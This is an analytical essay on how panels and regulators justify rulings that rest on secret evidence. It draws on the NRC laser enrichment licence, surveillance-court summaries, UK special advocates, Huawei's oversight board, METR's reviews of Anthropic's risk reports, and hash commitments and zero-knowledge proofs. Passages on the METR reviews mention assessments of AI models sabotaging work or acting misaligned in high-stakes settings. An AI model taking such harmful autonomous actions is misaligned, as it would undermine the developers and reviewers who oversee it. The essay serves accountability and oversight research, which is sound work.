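The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to rule directly on a dangerous technology. Enriched uranium fuels power stations, and a country that enriches it much further can use it in bombs. Global Laser Enrichment wanted to build a plant near Wilmington, North Carolina, to enrich uranium with a new laser process. Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012) describes it as the first commercial plant of its kind.

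In November 2010 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, petitioned the commission for a rule on proliferation, meaning the spread of nuclear weapons or the means to make them. The rule would have required every applicant for such a plant to assess that risk. The physicists feared that new methods would allow smaller plants that inspectors would find harder to detect. They also thought that a commercial success might attract countries that wanted weapons.

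A board of three administrative judges held a hearing on the licence on 11 and 12 July 2012. Much of the discussion was classified, so the transcript could not be released quickly. A week later, the board published the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order (Concerning Evidence Admitted During the Proceeding)* (2012), which listed the title of each admitted exhibit and labelled it as public, proprietary, security-related, export-controlled or secret. Of the company's 23 admitted exhibits, 18 were public. Several documents, including the staff's safety report, appeared in both public and non-public versions. The public exhibits included a formal dissent by four members of the commission's staff about how the commission licensed new plants, and management's replies.

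A release panel could use this list as a template for the front page of its annex. The list shows readers how much material is closed, on what grounds, and which part of the case that material concerns. The panel would need to leave out the witnesses' names, which the board gave even for its secret exhibits.

Publishing the ruling itself went less smoothly. In August the board postponed it, citing the challenge of safeguarding classified and other non-public information in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Expected Date of Initial Decision* (2012). It authorised the licence on 19 September. *US nuclear commission authorizes laser enrichment* (2012) reports that the company and the commission's staff had until 1 October to propose redactions to the unclassified part, so the public knew the outcome but could not yet read the reasons. A letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission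 to a member of the public shows that the staff issued the licence on 25 September, six days before that deadline, so it was probably in force before the public could read the reasons. The board might have avoided this by writing the open part for publication from the start.

The physicists' petition was still pending. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted by Foreign Policy Blogs (2012), complained that the commission had considered the plant's physical security without explicitly addressing the threat to the nuclear non-proliferation system. The commission had heard from 2,389 commenters on the petition, most of whom sent identical emails supporting it. Only two comment letters opposed it.

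The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused the petition in June 2013, more than eight months after it had licensed the plant. *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) is a long, reasoned ruling that is good in form. It answers the petition point by point and sorts the comments into 19 categories. The commission explained that a company's assessment would be of little value because the company has no access to intelligence about which countries want weapons. It argued that its existing rules on guarding plants, material and secrets already dealt with the risks, and it left wider policy to the State Department and other agencies. It said that whether a licence might show other countries that a technology works was "not a consideration in the NRC licensing process".

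The point about intelligence is fair but answers only part of the petition. Some of the physicists' questions were about the technology, such as whether someone could build a similar plant undetected, and a company knows a good deal about its own technology. Global Laser Enrichment had already produced a proliferation assessment for its own purposes. According to the petition, it had done so without revealing secrets or adding much to the cost. The commission confirmed that it had not considered this assessment when it reviewed the licence.

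The commission cited a 1999 State Department assessment to show that somebody had examined the question. That assessment had supported the decision to let the technology into the United States from Australia, but the commission did not explain there what the assessors had found. Readers could therefore learn why the commission would not ask the question, but not why anyone thought the answer was reassuring. Even the secret exhibits might not have fully answered the main public objection, because it concerned a matter the commission had left to other agencies.

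The commissioners approved the refusal but gave the physicists a little of what they wanted. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Requirements* (2013), they told the staff to review periodically whether the rules were robust enough for new enrichment technologies, and to communicate better. The company has now applied to build a laser plant in Kentucky, and the commission's *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC; (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026) announces another mandatory hearing. The board is to decide whether the application meets the commission's licensing and environmental standards, and the commission lists no separate proliferation assessment. This time a local group has asked for a hearing of its own, according to PolicyRisk's *Lasers for Uranium in Kentucky* (2026). The staff expect to finish their safety report in January 2027.

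The four cases fit the drafting rule to different degrees.

| Case | What had to be open | What could stay closed | Does it fit the drafting rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surveillance court, section 402** | Significant interpretations of the law, or a summary of them | Operational facts, and a whole opinion if the director grants a waiver | Partly. The law comes out, but the facts that decided the case may not. |
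| **ZZ** | The essence of the grounds | The evidence, and details of the grounds where strictly necessary | Yes for the person affected, though the public has no right to the same information |
| **TikTok v. Garland** | All the reasons, by the Court's own choice | Classified evidence, which the Court did not use | Yes, because the holding needed no annex |
| **Laser enrichment licence** | Public versions of the main documents, and a list of exhibits | Secret, proprietary and export-controlled exhibits | Not on proliferation, which the commission left largely to other agencies |

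### How annexes go wrong

Annexes tend to grow because an official may lose a career for publishing a secret but will seldom face consequences for withholding a harmless page. Labelling every exhibit makes this growth visible, and most of the company's exhibits in the laser case did stay public. However, one hearing can't show that the labels caused this, and a label doesn't prove that an exhibit belonged in its category. The European rule is stronger as written because authorities can no longer rely on material they keep closed without good reason. A release panel could apply this rule to developers by disregarding any favourable test result that a developer refuses, without good reason, to let the panel summarise in public.

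Secret precedent builds up when panels interpret their standard in the annex and then follow that interpretation in later cases. Section 402 addresses this for new opinions of the surveillance court, but it has worked less well for old ones. The Intercept's *ACLU Wants Secret Surveillance Laws Made Public* (2016) reported the government's position that the section did not cover opinions from before the Act. In October 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union and a Yale clinic asked the court to unseal its significant opinions from 11 September 2001 to June 2015, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In U.S. Congress (2021), a House committee instructed the director of national intelligence to complete a one-time review of the older opinions within a year, which suggests that some were still unpublished.

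Preventing secret precedent is much easier than publishing it years later. A panel can forbid its members to interpret the standard in an annex, or to rely on a closed finding in a later case until they have published a gist of it. It should also keep a public index of its rulings, including any it withholds completely. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel (ASLBP)* index for 2012 lists 27 rulings and marks one, about a nuclear fuel factory, as withheld from public disclosure. Outsiders can't read that ruling, but they know that it exists, whom it concerns and when the board made it.

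For someone in ZZ's position, the most serious objection is that they cannot answer secret evidence. Knowing the essence of the grounds gives them something to deny, and Britain also allows a special advocate, a lawyer who can see the closed material, to argue on their behalf. But a person who knows only the essence may not realise which fact would clear them, such as an alibi for a date they haven't been told.

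In technology cases, secrecy often puts different people at a disadvantage. Global Laser Enrichment had supplied some of the secret exhibits itself, so it had little reason to complain about not seeing them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported in its licence announcement that it had received no requests for a contested hearing, and no opponent of the plant took part in the mandatory hearing. Secrecy mainly affected outsiders such as the physicists. The same will often be true of a release panel's rulings, because a developer can usually see how its own model performed. But if the panel hides its test questions so that developers can't train models to pass, it should at least tell the developer which ability crossed the threshold and let it submit evidence on that point.

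A gist can mislead even if every word in it is true. Suppose an annex records that a model helped volunteers with two tasks out of nine, and only after the testers had removed its safeguards. "The model gave volunteers significant help with dangerous tasks" would be accurate but misleading. "The model helped volunteers with a minority of the tasks, and only without its safeguards" reveals almost nothing more and lets the developer argue about whether those facts justify a refusal.

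Section 402 guards against misleading summaries by requiring the attorney general to state that the summary is not the court's own, but this warning doesn't make the summary more accurate. The attorney general also leads the department that argues for surveillance before the court, and the section doesn't require the judges to approve the summary. There is little evidence about how accurate such summaries are, because checking one requires reading the secret opinion. A panel can reduce the risk by writing its own gists and asking a reader with access to the annex what an ordinary person would conclude from each one. If the annex contradicts that conclusion, the gist needs rewriting.

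### Signs that the real reason is in the annex

The tribunal in ZZ's case admitted that its reasons were in the closed judgment. Usually readers have to infer this by comparing parts of the open ruling. If the standard requires "substantial" help with a weapon and the published findings describe only "some" help, either the panel has misapplied its standard or it knows more than it published. Similarly, if a panel approves a model only on condition that the developer deletes its training data on a certain subject, and the ruling never otherwise mentions that subject, the panel has probably discussed it in the annex.

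Comparing a ruling with earlier ones is also useful. If a panel refuses one model for reasons that applied equally to a model it approved a few months before, something other than those reasons must explain the different outcomes. Readers should also check whether the panel has answered the main public objection or passed it to another body, as the nuclear commission largely did with proliferation.

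A statement like the Supreme Court's footnote gives readers some reassurance. If a panel regularly writes that "the outcome rests only on the grounds stated here", readers can notice when a later ruling omits it. They still have to take the statement on trust, and panel members who have read alarming secret evidence may not be able to disregard it. The panel could vote provisionally on the open evidence before anyone reads the annex, and later publish whether the result changed.

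None of these signs proves that a panel is hiding its reasons. Committees also write inconsistent rulings because they are in a hurry, or because the members agreed on the outcome but not on the argument. Misusers can notice the signs too, and an unexplained condition may point them to the subject the panel wanted to protect. Even so, the panel would do better to admit that a ground is missing than to give a plausible substitute. If it gives a substitute, a developer that corrects the published fault will apply again, and the panel will have to refuse it again for the reason it never gave.

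## Having outsiders check what the public cannot see

Someone who suspects that a panel's real reason is in the closed annex can't check this by reading the open ruling. A reviewer independent of the panel has to read the annex and report publicly on it. In the imaginary refusal, a reviewer could read the six withheld pages of trial results and tell the public whether the trial supports the finding, whether publishing the pages would be dangerous, and whether anything in them favours the developer.

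Readers still have to trust the outside reviewer, but the reviewer has less reason to defend the decision than the people who made it. The reviewer must also be free to disagree in public, because an endorsement means little if the reviewer could not have refused to give it.

The most detailed public examples come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR has reviewed OpenAI's testing of its open-weight models and, since 2025, several risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In these reports Anthropic judges the dangers of its own products and leaves out some of the evidence, so it needs an outside check more than an independent panel would.

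### Four criteria for judging redactions

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the risk that the company's models would take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR. It had given METR the full text and the redacted text, and had asked for a public opinion on the redactions. METR judged them by four criteria, which it used again in March 2026:

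1. **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
2. **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the company gave publicly.
3. **Balance:** whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
4. **Materiality:** whether any redaction matters to a substantive disagreement between the reviewer and the report.

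A redaction can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, a company might truthfully label a paragraph a trade secret even though it also contains the main evidence against the company's conclusion. The fourth criterion is rather narrow as worded, because it covers only points on which the reviewer disagrees. Readers would also want to know whether a redaction hid the main support for a claim the reviewer accepted.

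METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's redactions, which covered technical details such as how the company trained its models and filtered their training data. METR found the redactions fairly small and, on balance, justified by Anthropic's stated aims of preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was complete.

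METR told readers that only one set of redactions was material to its assessment. Anthropic had withheld the information it used to rule out dramatic differences in ability between certain models. METR agreed that the details should be withheld but recommended a public summary, and Anthropic added one. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing had gone into the newer model, without publishing the estimate. A reviewer can therefore help improve a public summary before publication as well as judge it afterwards.

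The March 2026 report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 contained five redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR accepted the label "intellectual property protection" for four of them, though it noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. These corrections are small but useful, because a reader who sees five gaps in a report about catastrophic risk might otherwise imagine something much worse.

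### Evidence that was never in the report

These criteria apply only to material that a company removes from its report. A company can also leave evidence out from the start, and the state laws on AI safety documents allow this when they require only summaries. The section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether AI could automate research contained no redactions for METR to judge. But METR noted that the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to exclude it. In March, METR made a similar reservation about information it had received in private correspondence. A release panel should ask its reviewer about omissions as well as redactions.

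METR could still judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion. In its original review, it found that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. One problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, which readers could hardly have noticed without seeing the answers. METR did agree that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

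METR also prepared an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both reviews, recommended the original to readers, and promised a further review if changes to the final text affected its opinions. Without such an arrangement, a company could quietly fix whatever the reviewer criticised, or publish a text that the reviewer never saw.

Readers also cannot see the answers a company gives its reviewer privately. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen of its questions for the March review privately, and some of the answers persuaded METR to drop or soften a criticism. It marked a dropped criticism as "resolved by private correspondence" instead of deleting it, so readers learn that METR had a concern and that the answer satisfied it, but not what the answer was. Some private answers also counted against the company. Anthropic told METR that one experiment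 had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR reported this and said it now thought other experiments in the report were slightly more likely to contain undetected problems.

### The standard statement and the veto

By May 2026 METR was putting a short statement about redactions at the top of its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". The statement gives readers METR's judgment of whether the redactions mattered, which they could not easily infer from the amount of missing text, since a company might remove fifty harmless pages or one decisive number. It is also short enough to repeat, so readers will notice if a later report lacks it.

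The companies received the draft of that report for information, not approval, but they could leave the exercise silently. This weakens the report as evidence about the industry, because a company with embarrassing results could have withdrawn.

A veto creates the same problem in a stronger form. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could block their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. After its comments, the authors made minor changes, mostly to wording, and kept their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review but less so about the arrangement, because a reviewer whose work is blocked has nowhere to say so, and the public sees only the reviews the company tolerated. The authors expected different terms in future. A release panel should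 give its reviewer at least the right to announce that a review took place and that the panel blocked its publication.

### When the reviewer can't show its evidence

In November 2026 METR published a review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had much better access for this review, and the published version was far more heavily redacted. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR interviewed researchers and received test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training progress between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

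METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

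This could mean commercial confidentiality, which Anthropic could waive, or a danger to the public from faster progress everywhere, which would remain even if Anthropic waived confidentiality. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish seemed to rely on both in a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

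Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. Readers who cannot see the evidence can still give this judgment some weight, because it comes from a competent group that did see it.

Part of the evidence is also public. A composite of many benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Someone relying on these figures alone could therefore reasonably believe that progress had hardly sped up, or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR had further grounds for its estimate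 of about two, but readers can't examine all of them. They also can't check much of the basis for METR's rough estimate that AI caused about 80% of the increase, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on that question.

Hidden evidence can be more informative than the published evidence without being more alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to make. That may be right, since METR called the redacted evidence the most informative. But METR also warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

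The review's clearest achievement was testing a sentence Anthropic had already published. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public gist was defensible word by word but gave a misleading impression, which only someone with access to the full report could have caught.

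METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, also recorded an important disagreement with Anthropic about the outcome, despite the redactions. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

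They did stop other people from checking METR. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, had argued against this kind of opacity six weeks earlier, writing in a personal capacity. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that outside scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence also lets others tell a rigorous evaluator from one who is too friendly to the company. The November assessment didn't meet that standard, and METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

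A second reviewer would help in a case like this. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would put the evidence before people the company had not chosen. A release panel could take a less drastic step and give the annex to two reviewers from different fields, who would report without consulting each other. If they agree, the public has less to take on trust, and if they disagree, it learns that the evidence is open to dispute.

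### Using an AI model to look for over-redaction

Anthropic tried another kind of check in August 2026, when it used a Claude model to examine the draft of its Risk Report for over-redaction. The model's response included a conflict-of-interest disclosure, which was apt because Anthropic trains Claude models and the report was about the dangers of Anthropic's models.

A model can compare every redaction with its stated reason in minutes, and no additional person learns the secrets. Routinely searching for unnecessary redactions also helps correct officials' tendency to withhold too much. But the company chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides whether to publish the result. This conflict of interest remains even if the company declares it. A panel could run the same check on its own secure computers with another developer's model, and have a person look at each passage before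 restoring it.

### Grading Huawei's security without listing the flaws

The British government had a similar problem with Huawei, a Chinese company whose equipment was common in UK telephone networks. The public wanted to know whether the equipment was secure, but a list of its flaws would have helped anyone planning to attack the networks. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff could examine its products and their source code, the instructions its programmers had written. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the work and reported on it publicly. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

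The board stated its main conclusion as a degree of assurance. In its early reports it was satisfied that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018 it could give "only limited assurance" of this. In 2019 it gave the same limited assurance, reported further significant technical problems, and said Huawei had made no material progress on the problems from the year before. Because the board used similar wording each time, readers could see that its opinion had worsened, but they did not learn how to attack anything.

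The 2019 report also gave reasons for the grade. It described general weaknesses in how Huawei wrote and maintained its software, and gave counts of certain bad practices in one product as evidence, but it did not identify individual flaws that an attacker could use. The network operators received those details privately. The report also said that the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Without that sentence, many readers would probably have taken "significant technical problems" to mean deliberate back doors.

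Huawei's place on the board looks like a weakness. The board had the accountants Ernst & Young audit whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and they found no major concerns. The board's reports are better evidence, since it criticised Huawei heavily in them while one of the company's executives was deputy chair. A more awkward limitation was that the centre could not confirm that the source code it had examined was exactly what ran in British networks. Anyone reviewing an AI model also has to ask whether the version they examined is the one in use, because a favourable report on one version is little evidence about another that the developer trained further before release.

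### Special advocates and their objections

A special advocate is a security-cleared barrister who represents the interests of a person excluded from a closed hearing. Parliament created the role in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, like ZZ's. The Attorney General, a government law officer, appoints the advocate, who reads the secret material, argues that the excluded person should see more of it, and challenges whatever remains closed.

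A release panel could use someone like this when a developer may not see all the evidence against its model. An advocate for the public might be more useful. In the laser enrichment hearing, for example, one could have asked the physicists' questions about proliferation.

In December 2011, 57 special advocates signed a response to the government's proposal to extend closed hearings to ordinary civil cases, calling the procedure inherently unfair. Their main complaint was that once they had read the secret material, they could not discuss the case with the person they represented unless the court allowed it. If the evidence placed a man at a meeting on a certain day, his advocate could not ask him where he was without permission, and requesting it could reveal the advocate's thinking to the government. They also complained that they had no practical way to call their own evidence, such as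 testimony from an independent expert, and that the government often disclosed material late. Parliament extended the procedure to civil cases in 2013.

Their experience suggests that reading everything is of limited use if the reader can't ask questions. METR's exchanges with Anthropic were more productive partly because METR could raise its doubts with the people who had run the experiments. A panel could give an advocate some of the same freedom by providing a technical expert who is also cleared to read the annex. It could also let the advocate send the developer a long list of questions on many subjects, so that no single question reveals what the annex contains.

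### What makes a check credible

The three arrangements differ in how much control they leave to the people under review.

| | METR's assessment, November 2026 | Huawei oversight board, 2019 | Special advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the reviewer?** | Anthropic gave METR access and could refuse requests. | The government set up the board, with places for Huawei. | The Attorney General appoints them. |
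| **Who controls the final text?** | METR controlled the conclusions, but Anthropic could redact the evidence. | The board | The judge writes the judgment, and the advocate publishes no report. |
| **What did the reviewer or the public go without?** | The public could not see most of the evidence METR found most informative. | The public did not get details of individual flaws. | Advocates usually cannot consult the person after reading the secret material. |
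| **Does the public see disagreement?** | Yes, with Anthropic and within METR's team | Yes, the board criticised Huawei. | Seldom in a particular case, because the arguments are closed |

The most serious weakness of the METR reviews is that Anthropic can choose and dismiss its reviewer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and social ties to the company that would disqualify an accountant from auditing it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

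METR is funded by donations, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR also published two substantial disagreements with Anthropic in 2026. This record answers the suspicion that METR merely approves what it is shown, but not the point about authority. A reviewer who needs to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and readers can't measure how much that matters.

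A release panel can avoid this by letting another body choose the reviewer for a fixed term with a fixed budget. Anthropic already had a similar option. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so.

The reviewer should also publish a list of what it asked for and did not get. In 2025 METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's opinion would depend on. METR could not publish the answers, but it published the questions, so other experts could see whether it had forgotten anything important. If the reviewer also listed the requests that were refused, they could tell whether something was missing from the review because the reviewer forgot to ask or because the panel was unwilling to share it.

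Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. If an annex could help someone make a weapon, the panel should have reviewers read it on the panel's premises and should check their public report for hazardous details before it appears. The panel needs the power to remove such details, but should not be able to change the reviewers' conclusion.

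## Proving a withheld finding with cryptography

Readers who can't see a closed annex have to trust whoever reviewed it, but two cryptographic tools can reduce how much trust they need. A hash commitment lets a panel prove later that it has not altered a secret document. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show straight away that a secret file passes a particular test. Google used both in March 2026 to support a finding about quantum computers while withholding the details. Within about two months, outsiders had forged a better proof and published a design much like the one Google was withholding.

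### Sealing a document with a hash

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a SHA-256 hash to an unknown document, or to find two documents with the same hash.

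The panel in the imaginary refusal could therefore print the hash of its six withheld pages in the open ruling. If it published the pages five years later, anyone could run them through the same function and compare the result with the printed hash. The two would differ if even one digit had been changed. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the panel can no longer swap the pages for more convenient ones without being detected.

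A hash hides a document only if nobody can guess what the document contains. Suppose the panel published a hash of just the weapon's name. A reader with a list of fifty weapons could hash each name and look for a match. The panel can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before hashing it, and keeping that number secret until it reveals the document.

Anthropic published commitments of this kind on 7 April 2026. Its researchers had used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of flaws in other organisations' software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that more than 99% of these flaws still had no fix, so describing them would have helped attackers. They instead published hashes of some of the reports and attack programs, and promised to release each document after the software's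 maintainers had time to respond. They also acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about what is in a file, which could even be empty.

Until the panel reveals the document, a hash commits the panel to that document but is not yet evidence. An outside reviewer can make the hash more useful by hashing the annex they read and reporting whether the result matches the hash in the ruling. If it does, the public knows that the reviewer saw the same document that the panel sealed.

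By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had 7,349 hashes in a public ledger. A new entry shows only a hash and a date. After telling the maintainers about the flaw, Anthropic adds its assessment of its severity, and it names the software when the period for private fixes ends. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash but marks any entry it withdraws.

The ledger also shows what a panel should be careful about. Its dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash was first listed, so an outsider can be sure only that a document existed by the time its hash became public. A panel could settle the date by lodging its hashes with a public archive. The number of hashes can also mislead. In November Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws, mainly because many were duplicates. And although a commitment stops an organisation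 from changing a document, it can't force the organisation to publish it, so if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and the date.

### Showing that a hidden object passes a test

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose Ana has two pens, one red and one green, that look identical to her colour-blind friend Ben, and she wants to prove to him that their colours differ. Ben holds the pens behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If the pens were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. If she is right all twenty times, Ben is convinced that the colours differ,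 but he still doesn't know which pen is red.

For more complicated claims, a computer program does Ben's job. The security company Trail of Bits describes a simple case in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. A program adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5. The accompanying proof lets anyone verify that the program ran and produced 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. If the program tests a secret file instead of adding numbers, the proof shows that the file passed.

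### Google's hidden circuits

Elliptic curve cryptography protects much web traffic and the signatures that authorise Bitcoin payments. A large enough quantum computer could break it. No such computer exists yet, so the people planning to replace this cryptography want to know how large one would have to be.

On 31 March, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced Google's new estimates. One version of the attack would need fewer than 1,200 logical qubits (the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes). The other would need fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Google estimated that either version could run in minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth as many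 as earlier designs needed. A machine that had done half the work in advance could find the key behind a Bitcoin payment in about nine minutes, slightly less than the roughly ten minutes the network takes on average to record a payment.

Google's team had published its earlier attack designs in full, but this time it withheld the circuits, which are the step-by-step instructions for the quantum computer. The accompanying paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), describes three concerns. Detailed instructions might help an attacker who later obtained a suitable machine. The estimates of the computing resources an attack would need had to be public, because defenders who thought an attack was further away than it was might delay replacing their cryptography. But publishing estimates without evidence could also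 do harm, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, which a baseless alarm can damage. A zero-knowledge proof seemed to address all three concerns.

The proof worked roughly as follows:

1. Google published a hash of each secret circuit, to fix which circuit it was making claims about.
2. A checking program used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs, so Google could not choose easy ones.
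3. The program simulated the circuit on every input, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates.
4. Google published a proof that the program had run and that the circuit had passed within the stated limits.

Google tested 9,024 inputs so that a bad circuit would almost certainly fail. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. The chance has to be this small because Google could test privately. It could have kept making trivial changes to a bad circuit, each giving a new set of inputs, until one version passed by luck, but nobody could try anywhere near 2¹³⁰ versions. An error rate of up to 1% is acceptable because it would make the attack fail at most 1% of the time.

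The proof covered only the most computationally demanding step of the attack. It showed that this step takes at most 2.7 million gates in the version with fewer qubits. The full attack repeats the step 28 times, with about 197,000 extra gates each time, so the total is 28 × (2,700,000 + 197,000), or about 81 million. This is within the 90 million that Google announced, but the calculation of the total relies on ordinary published reasoning outside the proof. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits also assumes, without support from the proof, that engineers can keep error rates low in a machine far larger than any yet built.

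*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, made both points. The consultancy also objected that outsiders could now verify one fixed statement but not audit the work behind it, so they could not find mistakes in the design or improve it. It still advised its clients to build all new systems to resist quantum attacks, because preparing too late would be much worse than preparing too early. The evidence Google had published was at least enough for that decision.

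### A forged proof

On 17 April Trail of Bits published a false proof that Google's original verification software accepted. The proof was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which appeared to beat Google's circuits on every measure. The result came from flaws in the checking program, not from an advance in quantum computing. The flaws let a specially prepared file hide the resources its circuit used and include steps that no quantum computer could perform. The circuit really used almost six million Toffoli gates, and the company could have made the program report any number.

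Google had already fixed the flaws. Babbush and colleagues revised their paper on 15 April, noting that the new version fixed a bug affecting the soundness of the proof. Trail of Bits agreed that Google's scientific claims were unaffected.

The forgery worked without breaking the mathematics of zero-knowledge proofs. It correctly proved that Google's program had accepted a hidden file, but the program should have rejected that file. The proof itself did not reveal this, and readers knew only because Trail of Bits explained what it had done and released its code. A dishonest forger would have published the proof alone, leaving anyone who checked it with only the program's result. Trail of Bits concluded that these proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts.

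The problem arose partly because proving every step of a long computation takes a lot of computing power. Google's programmers had left out some safety checks, presumably to make the program run faster, and a panel with a limited budget would be tempted to do the same. But Google had also published the program with thorough instructions, which Trail of Bits credits for its discovery. A panel that wants to use such a proof should also publish its checking program, and pay people to attack it before relying on the result.

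These proofs can also become unreliable. Google's proof relied on elliptic curves, so the kind of computer Google warned about could one day forge it. Hashes and proofs are secure only as long as the underlying cryptography is. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of that cryptography without giving details.

### How long the secret lasted

On 1 June 2026, André Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. The paper describes circuits that do the same job as Google's with about 1.5% more qubits and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher also released the code, writing that he was following earlier papers, which aimed to make their results fully reproducible. He declined to discuss Google's arguments for secrecy.

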